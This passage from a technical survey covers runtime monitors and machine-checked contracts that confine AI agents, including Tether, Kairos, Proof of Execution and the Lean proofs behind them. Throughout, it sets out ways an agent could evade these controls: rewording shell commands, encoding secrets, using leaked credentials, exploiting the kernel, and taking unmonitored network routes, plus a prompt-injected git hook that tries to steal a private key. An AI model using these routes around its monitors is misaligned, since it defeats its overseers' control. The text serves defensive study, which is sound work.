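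The agents can also exceed the client's budget after a change that preserves mediation, because the theorem covers each trace separately. Suppose the agent has sent 8,000 requests when the firm switches models, which restarts the monitor with an empty trace. The agent can then send another 10,000. Both traces comply, but the client receives 18,000 requests. The firm therefore has to carry the old trace over to the new configuration.

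If the monitor keeps its trace, the firm can safely tighten the contract partway through. The refinement proof compares the two contracts at each event, given the same history, so the original contract allows every event that the stricter one allows. For example, if the client cuts the budget to 7,000 requests after the agent has sent 4,000, the monitor allows 3,000 more.

Proof-carrying contracts need a further check when someone adds a tool, because their guarantees rely on models of what each tool can do. Ciliberto and colleagues group tools and their models into modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Guarantees proved separately for each module hold for the combination only if any changes that running one module causes in another are already covered by the other module's proof. For example, a merchant may charge the family for an earlier payment while the agent is booking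 a hotel, so the payment module's proof must allow for charges that arrive when no payment tool is running.

New records can cause problems even if the old tools never change them. Suppose someone adds a list of completed purchases to the travel system. A cancellation makes an entry false if the entry means "the room is still booked", but not if it means only "the hotel issued a confirmation". Whoever adds the list therefore has to check the existing tools against it as well as the new ones.

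## Placing the monitor where effects happen

The rules so far apply to events, but a running agent produces network traffic, disk changes and new processes. The firm has to install software that catches each of these effects, turns it into an event, and holds the effect back until the monitor decides. Where the firm places that software determines which contracts it can enforce.

### The Effect Observability Assumption

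David and colleagues state what this software must achieve in their *Effect Observability Assumption*: every effect of the kinds the contract covers corresponds to an event, and mediation is complete. To apply the soundness theorem to a real system, a firm has to meet three obligations:

- **Event mapping:** each effect produces an event with the correct fields.
- **Mediation:** each event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and the effect cannot happen after a denial.
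- **Disclosure:** the event's declared flows include every disclosure that the firm has chosen to model.

A system can meet some of these obligations and fail the rest. The command `curl --json` sends a POST request, even though the command doesn't contain the word POST. If the interception software reads the method from the command's text and defaults to GET when it finds none, the monitor receives an event with the wrong method and allows a request that the contract forbids. A logging service that gets a copy of each request as it leaves can record every request correctly, but it fails the second obligation because a denial would come too late. A monitor that lets requests through when it is overloaded also fails the second obligation. The third obligation fails if the tool that uploads vulnerability reports doesn't label them.

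Lean checks none of this. David and colleagues describe the three obligations as the deployer's duties, not as lemmas. The firm has to close every route around the monitor, test that the routes are closed, and repeat the tests when the system changes.

If the agent installs a tool that loads code into the operating system's kernel or accesses hardware directly, that tool can act without producing events. David and colleagues therefore require tools that the agent acquires during its work to run in a sandbox. One option is seccomp-bpf, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a program can make to the kernel.

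### What a monitor can observe at each layer

A GET request passes through several layers on its way out. The model writes a tool call, the runtime starts the tool, a library builds the request and encrypts it, and the operating system sends the encrypted bytes. A monitor could intercept the request at any of these layers, but the information available differs:

| Place | What the event can contain | What it lacks |
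|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | the tool's name and arguments, including the HTTP method | anything a script or library does after the call starts |
| HTTP proxy that decrypts traffic | the host, method, page and content of each web request | files, programs, and traffic other than web requests |
| Operating-system calls | files opened, programs started, IP addresses and ports contacted | the method, page and content of an encrypted request |

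A *tool wrapper* is code that the runtime calls in place of the tool itself. It receives structured arguments and can identify the call's purpose, so it is the natural place to label an upload as a vulnerability report. But it covers only the tools that someone has wrapped. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that FORGE, which works at this level, does not cover raw network connections or the effects of shell commands. A wrapper can also miscount requests. If the agent opens a page in a browser, the wrapper receives one call, but the browser may send dozens of requests for images and scripts.

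An HTTP proxy receives those requests one by one. Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts the method and the page along with the content, so the proxy has to decrypt it first. It poses as the destination server using its own certificate, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. This works only if the agent's machine trusts the proxy's certificate. The firm also needs a firewall rule that forces all traffic through the proxy, because a program can ignore a proxy setting. And the firm has to trust the proxy itself, since it handles every password in readable form.

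Monitoring operating-system calls gives the widest coverage. A program in any language must make a *system call* to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server, so a monitor at this level catches even the effects of a script the agent has just written. For an encrypted web request, however, the monitor can record only an address, a port and unreadable bytes. It can't distinguish GET from POST using system calls alone, so it can't enforce the web test's limit on methods. It also can't enforce the limit of 10,000 requests, because one connection can carry many requests.

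A sensible arrangement for the web test would use all three layers. The proxy would supply the methods and count the requests, the operating system would block files and programs, and the wrapper would label the reports. Only one layer should report each request as an event, because if the wrapper and the proxy both did, every request would use two units of the budget.

### Why the text of a shell command is not enough

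Many agents have a general tool that passes a line of text to a shell, the program that runs commands on a computer. It is often hard to tell from the text what effects the command will have. `python3 check.py` runs whatever code is in the file at that moment, and `curl $TARGET` contacts whatever address the variable holds. No program can work out in advance what every possible script will do, so a monitor that reads only the text can't reliably predict a command's effects.

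Sistla and colleagues show how easily such guesses fail in Dogwood, the rule language that can refer to earlier events. When each event is just a command string, a rule can match a past command only by its exact text or by a wildcard for the whole text. A firm could forbid an upload after this command:

`cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`

The agent could then make the same copy with a different one:

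`cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`

Amazon's Strands Box improves on this by replacing the shell with its own version, which records the files that its built-in commands read and write. It doesn't do this for separate programs, so if the agent packs the inventory into an archive with tar, Strands Box records no file events.

Running the command to find out what it does isn't safe either, because if a script deletes a database, the monitor can detect this only after the deletion.

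### Running the command in a disposable copy

Tether instead runs the command in a place where its changes don't yet count:

1. It places an *overlay* over the file system. The command reads the real files, but anything it writes goes to a scratch folder.
2. It runs the command there and records the system calls with strace, a standard Linux tool.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point, then forwards or drops the request.
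4. It translates the system calls into abstract actions such as read, copy and upload, and the monitor checks each one against the policy.
5. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes in the scratch folder to the real files. Otherwise it deletes them.

The translation depends on a list of the files each process has read. When a process writes a file, Tether infers a copy if the process has read one other file, a combination if it has read several, and an ordinary write if it has read none. When one process's output becomes another's input, the list is passed on too, so splitting a copy into several stages doesn't hide the source. If a process has read a file and then contacts a server, Tether infers that it uploaded the file.

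Tether reports each network action under both the domain name and the IP address. If it reported only the domain name, a program could supply an approved name while connecting to a different host.

In the earlier example, the company inventory starts out labeled *sensitive* and the status report *public*. The policy permits uploads of public files only.

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label beforehand | Decision |
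|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to api.github.com | upload(report, api.github.com) | public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | public | allow |
| Upload the report to api.github.com | upload(report, api.github.com) | sensitive | deny |

For the first command, strace records that curl opened and read the report, connected to a server and sent data. Tether infers an upload, finds that the report is public, and forwards the request. The second command reads the inventory and writes to the report. No rule forbids this copy, so Tether applies the change and gives the report the inventory's label. The third command produces the same upload action as the first, but the report is now labeled sensitive, so Tether drops the held request and the data never leaves the machine.

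### Labels and false alarms

Copying over a file replaces its label, because the old content is gone. If the agent copied a public template over the report, it could upload the report again. If it only appended the template, the sensitive label would stay, because the inventory would still be in the file.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, the text that the model works from. `cp` copies data between files without showing it to the model, so the context stays public. `cat data/servers.csv` prints the inventory into the context, which becomes sensitive. From then on, Tether treats anything the agent writes as potentially derived from the inventory. The policy in the experiments checks the context's label as well as the file's, so after printing the inventory the agent can't upload even a public file to an outside server.

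Tether deliberately *over-approximates* by treating data as if it had flowed wherever it could have. System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not how it computed what it wrote. Suppose a script reads the inventory, ignores it, and writes the word "done" to a new file. Tether labels the new file sensitive, and uploading that file later triggers a false alarm. If Tether instead searched the new file for the inventory's text, it would miss data that a script had compressed or encrypted first.

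Search commands cause the same problem on a larger scale. The command `grep -r` opens every file in a folder to look for a word and prints only the matching lines. If one of the files is secret, Tether treats its content as having reached the model, even if none of its lines matched. A monitor that sees only system calls can't distinguish this search from a command that displays the secret. In Sistla and colleagues' tests, reads of secret or sensitive files accounted for 17 of the 74 false alarms.

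The opposite error can also occur when data moves without the usual system calls. Programs can exchange data through shared memory or through io_uring, a Linux interface that handles reads and writes in batches, so Tether blocks both. It can pause background processes that outlive their command, but it stops tracing when the main command ends, so a policy may have to forbid such processes. The prototype decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated servers in the experiments. A firm would need a full decrypting proxy and probably a faster tracer than strace, which slowed the experiments noticeably.

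### Holding effects that cannot be undone

Tether can delete staged file changes, but it can't take back a request it has forwarded. If a script sends a permitted request and then tries to change a protected file, Tether undoes the file changes, but the server has already received the request.

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos around the moment an effect becomes irreversible. The agent runs in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It can reach the outside only through its working folder, network connection and terminal, and all three pass through the monitor on the host computer. The agent needs no modification, and a request from a script reaches the monitor in the same form as one from a tool. The monitor can release each effect, refuse it, or defer the decision and let the agent carry on.

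Consider a user, Alice, who asks an agent to set up a code repository. An attacker has written an online guide that tells the agent to install a *hook*, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many honest projects install hooks too, so neither allowing nor refusing the file is clearly right. Kairos defers the decision:

1. It writes the hook to an overlay that only the agent can see.
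2. The agent continues and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook inside the microVM.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
4. With this evidence, a judge rejects the hook, and Kairos deletes it from the overlay.

Waiting helps here because the hook acts during the task, and Kairos has to settle every deferred effect when the task ends. A hook that did nothing until the following week would provide no evidence by then.

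How Kairos can delay an effect depends on the effect. It can *stage* a file change in the overlay. It can *stall* a request whose answer the agent doesn't need, by holding the request and giving the agent a fake reply that reports success. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a page, someone has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out. The prototype stalls requests that change something on the server, such as POST requests, and treats GET requests as ones that can't wait. So in the web test, Kairos could stall an upload to the dashboard, but deferral would help little with the thousands of page requests.

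Stalling partly answers the objection to holding back payments until a confirmation arrives, because the stand-in reply lets the agent continue. But the agent's later steps may depend on that reply, which may turn out to be false, so Kairos settles those steps together with the stalled request. If the judge refuses the request, Kairos discards the staged changes. It can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent that the request was never sent.

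#### How Kairos decides

For each effect, the policy checks whether an explicit rule forbids it, whether the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source, and whether the data it carries may go to that destination. Kairos blocks any effect that an explicit rule forbids, releases any that passes all three checks, and defers the rest to a judge, which can be a language model or a person. The judge can release only what the policy has deferred, so it can't override an explicit ban. If the judge doesn't answer, Kairos blocks the effect.

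To trace a value's origin, Kairos compares it with values the agent has read, ignoring spaces and capitalization. This avoids many of the false alarms that Tether's labels cause, but it is much easier to evade. If an agent encodes Alice's key before sending it, the text no longer matches, and the policy may treat it as harmless. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. If it does, they claim only that its effects must still pass through the monitor and that refused effects never happen.

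Their tests suggest that deferral is worthwhile. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when no attack was present. When the monitor instead refused everything the policy would have deferred, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. On open-ended tasks, deferral reduced usefulness more as held effects accumulated. Under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, compared with 62% for those that continued past two or more.

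AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so there was no microVM boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues instead wrote an adapter that passed named tool calls and arguments to Kairos. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive file operations and web requests, and the policy could use only paths, destinations and content. These results are therefore stronger evidence for deferral than for the choice of boundary.

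### Exclusive credentials and tamper-evident records

Instead of watching every route an effect might take, a firm can remove the agent's ability to use the other routes. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, divide the work among four components:

- The Planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action.
- The Gateway checks the proposal against the contract and signs an approval or a denial.
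- The Effector carries out approved actions. It alone holds the credentials needed to change anything.
- The Recorder keeps a signed log.

Suppose the dashboard in the web test accepts reports only from someone with a secret access key. If only the Effector has the key, the agent can't upload a report by itself, whatever script it writes. Before each upload, the Effector must send a record to the Recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. Rhodes and Kang prove that, under these conditions, no change within the system's declared boundary can happen without an earlier record. This follows because only the Effector can make the change, it always waits for the acknowledgement, and nobody can forge one.

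The guarantee works in one direction only. If the Effector crashes after the acknowledgement but before the upload, the log will show an upload that never happened. This is the safe kind of error for a budget, because the logged usage can be higher than the agent's actual usage but not lower.

Credentials also protect only what requires them. Anyone can send a GET request to a stranger's public website, so withholding access keys wouldn't keep the web test within its scope. For that test, the firm would have to restrict network access instead, for example by giving only the Effector's machine an internet connection.

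#### How the log reveals changes

Each record contains a hash of the one before it. If an attacker edits record 2, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. To hide the edit, the attacker would have to rewrite record 3 and every later record, and re-sign them all with the Recorder's key. Removing records from the end would leave a shorter chain that still looked consistent. Rhodes and Kang address this by giving each valid run a certificate that contains a hash of the whole log.

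A separate program, the validator, then checks the log to confirm that every effect has a matching Gateway approval that was valid at the time and covered the action, and that no effect followed from a denial. Because this check runs after the effects occur, it reveals violations but can't prevent them. Preventing them depends on the Gateway and on the Effector following its decisions.

The design fails if a credential leaks. An agent that finds a copy of the dashboard's key in an old configuration file can upload anything. Because the upload leaves no record, the chain stays intact and the validator accepts the log. In Rhodes and Kang's tests, the validator rejected every run in which an action had bypassed the Gateway, but those actions had left records that it could check.

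Their mathematical guarantee makes this dependence explicit. It limits the chance that an attacker can produce a log that passes validation although the system broke one of its promises. Apart from tiny terms for broken signatures and hashes, the limit is

ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first term is the chance that an effect goes unrecorded, the second that a step used an undeclared input, and the third that the Recorder's clock ran backwards. If the chance of an unrecorded effect were one in a thousand, the limit would be at least 0.1%, however strong the signatures. Rhodes and Kang give no values for these terms, which depend on how well a firm manages its keys and systems.

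### What each design has to trust

Each design moves trust away from the language model and onto other components:

| Design | Components that must work correctly |
|---|---|
| David and colleagues | the monitor's code, the points where it intercepts effects, and the contract |
| Tether | the host's kernel, the system-call tracer, the overlay, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
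| Kairos | the host computer, the microVM's isolation, and the monitor |
| Proof of Execution | the Gateway, the Recorder and their signing keys, and the Effector with its exclusive credentials |

The last three also rely on a correctly written policy or contract.

Tether falls well short of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely, because it trusts the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The agent's commands run on the same kernel that traces them, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw could escape the monitor. Sistla and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. Kairos gives the agent its own kernel inside a microVM, so an agent that took control of that kernel would still be confined to the microVM. The trusted host software is still large, but the agent can reach it only through a few narrow channels.

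Hempel and colleagues must also assume that the model provider doesn't work with the attacker. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads may travel there, and Kairos logs this traffic but releases it without applying the policy. A firm can avoid sending this traffic out by running the model inside the microVM.

The judge in Kairos is outside the trusted base for confinement, because no effect can leave without a decision even if an attacker fools the judge. The judge can still make the wrong decision about a deferred effect, so the firm again depends on a fallible language model for those effects unless it uses a human reviewer or refuses them all.

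## What the machine-checked proofs establish

Once a firm has placed its monitor correctly, it still depends on the monitor's decisions. David and colleagues list fourteen statements about contracts and monitors that Lean has checked. Some required a substantial argument, while others assume most of what they conclude. Lean accepts both kinds, so anyone who relies on a machine-checked result has to read its premises.

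### Soundness

A trace satisfies a contract if every event in it is admissible given the events before it. The monitor starts with an empty realised trace, appends each proposed event that is admissible given the realised trace so far, and drops the rest. The soundness theorem is that for every finite proposed trace *P*, the realised trace Run(*P*) satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds before the agent has proposed anything and that one more proposal can't make it false:

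1. Before the first proposal, the realised trace is empty. It contains no events, so it contains no inadmissible ones.
2. Suppose the realised trace τ satisfies the contract, and the agent now proposes an event *e*.
   - If *e* is inadmissible, the monitor denies it. The realised trace is still τ, which satisfies the contract.
   - If *e* is admissible, the monitor allows it, and the realised trace becomes τ followed by *e*. Every event in τ has the same events before it as it had earlier, so it is still admissible. The monitor has just checked *e* against τ. The longer trace therefore satisfies the contract too.

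Every finite proposed trace is some number of single proposals, so the claim holds for all of them.

The proof needs no assumption about the agent, because *P* can be any finite sequence of events. The agent may learn from denials and try a new host after each one, but at any moment it has made a finite sequence of proposals. The theorem also covers an agent that never stops, because any violation would happen after finitely many events.

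The argument relies on one fact about the monitor, that it checks each event against the realised trace. If a monitor restarts its count at zero after a crash, it checks *e* against a shorter history than τ, so the second step of the proof fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof never uses the content of the five clauses. If someone left the disclosure clause out of the definition of admissibility, Lean would still accept the soundness theorem, because the same faulty definition would determine both what the monitor allows and what counts as compliance. A person has to read the definition to notice that the clause is missing. The Lean model also uses one general record for the parameters of all event classes, instead of separate fields for network, file and execution events, so a firm has to convert its own events into that form and check the conversion.

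### Transparency

The contract monitor's transparency needs a separate proof from its soundness, because a monitor that denies everything is also sound. David and colleagues define transparency, but their list of Lean theorems doesn't include a proof that the contract monitor is transparent. The proof below follows from their definitions, but it is not theirs and no proof assistant has checked it.

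Let *P* satisfy the contract. The claim is that after *k* proposals, the realised trace consists of exactly the first *k* events of *P*.

1. Before the first proposal, *k* is zero and the realised trace is empty, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds after *k* proposals. Because *P* satisfies the contract, its next event is admissible given the first *k* events. The realised trace consists of exactly those events, so the monitor allows the next one, and the claim holds after *k* + 1 proposals.

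After the last proposal, the realised trace is therefore *P* itself, as transparency requires.

The deny-everything monitor fails at the second step with the first request. It denies a GET request to api.example.com, even though that request is admissible given an empty trace.

### What the other Lean theorems contribute

The table grades the main results by how much the proof adds to its premises. David and colleagues did not assign these grades, but they do state which theorems depend on assumptions that someone else has to justify.

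| Result | What the proof contributes | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the induction on proposals | the definition of admissibility |
| Refinement | a clause-by-clause comparison of two contracts | seven conditions, including identical accounting |
| Composition | a derivation of each contract from their combination | compatible contracts |
| Decidability of the five-clause test | a procedure for the whole test | a procedure for each component |
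| Determinism of the monitor | nothing, since any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs | nothing |
| Bad prefixes | almost nothing, as printed | nothing |
| Undecidability of certifying tools | a transfer from one undecidable question to another | the reduction between them |
| Observation boundary | a combination of two implications into one "if and only if" | both implications |

Lean helps most with refinement and composition, because their proofs depend on the details of the clauses. For example, the refinement theorem would be false if it didn't require both contracts to count requests in the same way. A handwritten proof could easily omit that condition, but Lean would not accept a proof without it. The decidability result is also derived, but Lean checks only that the test always gives an answer. The bounds on the test's running time are supported by a written argument.

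#### Violations that nothing can repair

The bad-prefix proposition is meant to show that contracts are safety properties. As printed, its claim is that if a finite trace violates the contract, then some prefix of that trace does too. But every trace is a prefix of itself, so this is true of any rule.

The proposition is true of the rule that the last event must be a report to the dashboard. A trace that ends with a GET request breaks this rule, and it has a prefix that breaks the rule because every trace is a prefix of itself. But the rule isn't a safety property, because the agent can still repair the violation by sending a report.

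The stronger fact is that no extension of a violating trace satisfies the contract. This follows directly from the definitions, and the written proof of the proposition already contains the main idea. If a trace violates the contract, then for some *k* its *k*-th event is inadmissible given the *k* − 1 events before it. Whatever the agent does next, the longer trace has the same first *k* events, so its *k*-th event is still inadmissible and the longer trace also violates the contract.

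#### The missing half of the undecidability theorem

The undecidability theorem rules out a certifier that is right about every tool. Its premises are that a certain question is undecidable and that each instance of that question can be translated into a tool that is harmless exactly when the answer is yes. The translation is the hard part, and the paper constructs it from the halting problem in its text, but not in Lean.

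The theorem as printed also omits the condition that a program must be able to carry out the translation. Without this condition, the theorem fails for a language with only two tools, one that does nothing and one that writes a local file. Certifying these tools is trivial. But a translation that maps every program that runs forever to the harmless tool, and every program that halts to the tool that writes a file, satisfies the printed premises. The theorem would then wrongly imply that no program can tell the two tools apart.

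The conclusion is wrong because computing that translation would require solving the halting problem. The translation in the paper's text avoids this problem because it only inserts a given program into a fixed template. The result about real tool languages therefore stands, but it depends mostly on the argument in the text.

#### The observation-boundary theorem

A monitor observes only some features of each event. Two traces look the same to it if their events match, one by one, in every feature it observes. A rule is *observable* if any two traces that look the same to the monitor either both comply with it or both violate it. According to the observation-boundary theorem, a monitor can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is observable and has the bad-prefix property.

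The Lean version of the theorem assumes that every rule the monitor enforces has those two properties, and that the monitor enforces every rule that has them. Together, these assumptions are the theorem's conclusion. David and colleagues call the theorem a schema and say that both assumptions need separate justification. The following analysis, which is not theirs and has no machine-checked proof, shows that one assumption is always true and the other is often false.

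Take any deterministic monitor that can only allow or deny, and that decides using only what it has observed. Suppose it enforces some rule, and let *P* be a trace that complies with the rule. By transparency, the monitor allows every event in *P*. The two properties follow:

- **No repairs.** If the agent stops partway through *P*, the monitor has made the same decisions up to that point and has allowed everything. The realised trace is a prefix of *P*, and by soundness it complies. Every prefix of a compliant trace therefore complies, which means that no extension can repair a violation.
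- **Observability.** Let *Q* be a trace that looks the same as *P*. At each step the monitor has observed the same things as it would with *P*, so it allows every event in *Q* too. By soundness, *Q* complies.

The converse does not hold for an arbitrarily chosen monitor. The web-test contract is observable and no extension repairs a violation of it, but the deny-everything monitor doesn't enforce it because that monitor isn't transparent.

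Each such rule has at least one monitor that enforces it, provided that the empty trace complies. Ray's construction gives a monitor that allows an event exactly when the realised trace with that event added would comply.

This construction needs the stronger fact about violations that no later action can repair. For example, the rule that a trace must be empty or end with a report has the bad-prefix property as printed, but no monitor can enforce it. The monitor must allow the GET request to leave the sequence "GET, report" unchanged, and the agent may then stop without reporting.

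A monitor that is an actual program must also be able to recognise compliant traces, which is one of Ray's conditions. For a contract, this construction produces the contract monitor itself, so the firm can rely on the soundness and transparency proofs and doesn't need the boundary theorem.

### What Tether's proofs add

A monitor can enforce its contract perfectly and still let the agent leak a secret, if the contract permits it. The proofs for Tether address this by checking what a set of rules achieves. Sistla and colleagues define their policy language in Lean and prove four properties of it:

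- If a rule denies an action, adding more rules that allow it doesn't change the decision.
- One policy can *require* another. Anything the required policy denies remains denied, whatever the other rules and defaults are.
- The order in which an author writes the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action changes none of the labels on files, nor the agent's privileges, nor the label on its context.

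These properties make a policy safer to edit. Someone who adds an exception for uploads can't accidentally permit what a required policy forbids. But the properties hold for every policy in the language, including one that allows everything.

The seven invariants are about one particular policy, the 24 rules from the experiments. Each invariant holds after any finite number of allowed actions:

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
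|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent's context contains nothing secret at the start, no secret data ever enters it. |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges. |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change, create or delete protected system files, except those on a list of exemptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot change any protected file except cache files. |
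| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts. Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services, such as its database. |
| Host blocklist | The agent cannot send data to a blocked host. |
| Host allowlist | The agent can use only local hosts, the application's services and the hosts declared for the task. |

The host invariants are only as strict as the policy's blocklist and allowlist. By default, the blocklist is empty and the allowlist admits every host, so both invariants are true but restrict nothing until someone changes the lists.

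The proof of the invariant about secret access uses induction to cover traces of any length. The labels, from lowest to highest, are public, internal, sensitive and secret. Only two of the eleven kinds of abstract action, reading a file and receiving network data, can change the context's label. Each sets it to the higher of the old label and the new data's label. The policy denies both actions when the data is secret, so a context that is at most sensitive before an action is at most sensitive afterwards. By induction, it stays at most sensitive after any number of actions.

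That argument covers only the label on the context. The full invariant also tracks the data and guarantees that nothing labeled secret at the start reaches the context by any route, including through copies.

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, but Lean's kernel checks every step, so this doesn't weaken them. The translation from Linux system calls into abstract actions, which they call the *semantic contract*, is less well supported because they test it but don't prove it. Their test program generates random chains of file operations and performs each operation by a randomly chosen method. It then compares Tether's decision with the decision for the correct abstract actions.

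Earlier versions of Tether did not track hard links, which give one file two names. If Tether misses a hard link to a secret file, the second name may have a public label, and the agent can then read the secret under that name. The invariant would still hold for the abstract trace, because the trace would record only a read of a public file.

### Commitment and completion

The theorems in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* are about states instead of events. A *state* is what the tools would report at a given moment about everything the contract covers, such as the money committed and the bookings made. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, including halfway through a payment. They publish a Lean 4 mechanisation with their written proofs.

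Their results use seven numbered assumptions. The examples of failures below are illustrations based on the travel contract.

| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements. | A bug lets a false proof through. |
| A2, coverage | A tool's model includes every state that can occur while the tool runs. | The model omits a booking fee that the tool adds to the recorded total. |
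| A3, initialisation and control | The Airlock's own control step starts the contract only in a compliant state, and keeps it compliant between calls. | The control step waits too long and misses the deadline. |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked. | It checks a booking for €500 and then runs one for €900. |
| A5, fidelity | The state is a true description of the world when the contract starts, and remains one. | A hotel charges more than the ledger shows. |
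| A6, adequacy | If the description is true and meets the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended. | The family meant the budget to include flights, but the clause covers only hotels. |
| A7, isolation | The agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs. | The agent books a room directly on the hotel's website. |

The *commitment theorem* needs only A1 to A4. It says that once the contract has started, every state satisfies the clauses until the contract closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is another induction, this time over the operations that the Airlock runs:

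1. By A3, the contract starts in a compliant state.
2. When the Airlock runs its control step from a compliant state, A3 says that every state in the step's model complies. By A2, every state that actually occurs is in the model.
3. When the Airlock runs a tool call, A4 says that the checker has accepted a proof for that call. By A1, the proved statement is true, so every state in the tool's model complies. By A2, every state that actually occurs is in the model.

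Suppose the ledger total is €1,400 and the agent tries to book a room for at most €500. The model allows any recorded total from €1,400 to €1,900 during the call, and the proof shows that none of these exceeds €2,000. The theorem holds whichever total occurs and whether or not the booking succeeds.

The *completion theorem* covers how a contract ends. It applies to contracts with a standard form, in which the agent collects payment by proving the goal. Such a contract ends in at most one of three ways:

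- It is void because the conditions for starting didn't hold, and the agent never makes a call.
- It is settled, which means that the agreed payment procedure ran from a state in which the goal held.
- It is terminated, which means that the agreed procedure, such as a refund, ran after the control step found a reason to end the contract.

The family therefore can't veto the agency's €300 once the agent has proved the goal, and the agency can't start the payment procedure without that proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal, or that a bank will complete the transfer.

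If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination must begin by then. Ciliberto and colleagues get this result by adding a clause that the time must be no later than day 30 while the contract is ongoing. The people who write the control step must therefore make sure that the refund procedure finishes or gives up in time. If it could hang, its model would have to include an ongoing contract on day 31, which breaks the clause, and nobody could prove A3.

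### From a true record to a safe world

The commitment theorem guarantees that the ledger stays within €2,000, but the family cares about the money that leaves its account. Ciliberto and colleagues use A5 and A6 to connect the ledger to the account. With A1 to A6, they prove that the world itself stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes.

Their payment ledger shows how the two added assumptions work together. The ledger doesn't try to record what each hotel has charged. It records *reservations*, the most that each hotel may charge, and the argument has two parts:

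actual charges ≤ recorded reservations ≤ budget.

A5 implies that charges ≤ reservations, because a ledger counts as a true description only if the reservations cover the charges. The contract's clause adds that reservations ≤ budget. Together, these inequalities imply that the charges can't exceed the budget, so A6 follows.

For the three nights in the travel contract, the reservations were €900, €500 and €500, or €1,900 in total. If the hotels charge €870, €500 and €480, the family pays €1,850. The ledger total is €50 higher, but it is still correct because it is only an upper limit on what the family pays.

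The Airlock records each reservation before it sends the payment instruction because of A5. If it sent the instruction first, the hotel could charge €900 before the ledger showed it. Recording first briefly makes the ledger total too high, which is harmless.

A5 also depends on the payment provider. Suppose the last hotel adds €150 for the minibar and the provider lets the charge through. If all three hotels otherwise charge the full amounts, the family pays €900 + €500 + €650 = €2,050, while the ledger shows €1,900. Every proof the Airlock accepted is correct and every clause holds for the ledger, but the family has overspent. Lean can't detect this because the mistake is in a premise about the provider.

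The ledger can still protect the family after the contract has closed and the Airlock has stopped. Late charges can't exceed the reservations as long as nobody can issue new payment instructions and the provider keeps to the limits.

The same reasoning applies to the goal. If A5 and A6 hold, settlement can begin only when the intended outcome holds in the world, but whether they hold depends on what the records mean. If a booking record means only that the hotel issued a confirmation, A5 is easy to satisfy, because that stays true after a cancellation. But the family might then pay the agency for a room that the hotel has since cancelled, so A6 fails if the family wanted a room. If the record means that the room is still booked, A6 is easier to satisfy, but A5 requires the system to notice every cancellation. Redefining the record only shifts the difficulty from one assumption to the other.

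A7 makes the whole argument independent of the agent. A2 and A5 cover everything that can happen while a tool runs, including anything the agent does by other routes. An agent with its own access to a mailbox could delete messages while a tool was reading them. Someone would then have to justify A2 and A5 again for each new agent, or use models so broad that no call could be proved safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under A7, anything that can happen during a call with the agent present could also happen with all of the agent's processes switched off. The family and the agency can therefore justify the tools once, without any agent, and the result applies to every agent. A7 plays much the same role as complete mediation does in the Effect Observability Assumption. An agent may have direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there, so isolation isn't strictly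 necessary. Isolation also restrains only the agent, so an employee of the travel agency who can log in to the same payment account could still make the ledger false.

Lean can help prove some of these assumptions. A3 is a statement about models, so someone can prove it before the contract starts, and the ledger example shows that A6 can sometimes be proved too. A2, A4, A5 and A7 depend on how real software and outside services behave, and a theorem that lists them as premises is no evidence that they are true.

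## Behaviour outside the modelled events

An agent can do harm even when the proof about its monitor is correct. Sometimes a premise of the soundness theorem is false for the running system. In other cases the premises are true and the realised trace complies with the contract, but the events don't record what made the behaviour harmful, or no clause forbids it.

| What happens | What is missing | Where it could show |
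|---|---|---|
| An effect never reaches the monitor | complete mediation | records kept by someone else, such as the client's server logs |
| The monitor receives the wrong event | correct event mapping | a disagreement between the monitor's log and another record |
| An allowed message has harmful content | a field or label for the content | the message itself, if somebody kept it |
| The timing of requests carries information | a clause about time | statistical patterns in the log |
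| Permitted actions do harm | a rule against that harm | the finished work |
| Visible actions depend on a secret | a view of more than one run | repeated runs with different secrets |

### Missing and mistaken events

Suppose someone gives the agent's machine a second network connection that bypasses the monitor. The agent sends 4,000 requests through the monitor and 300 over the other connection. The realised trace contains 4,000 events and complies with the contract, but mediation is incomplete, so the soundness theorem doesn't apply.

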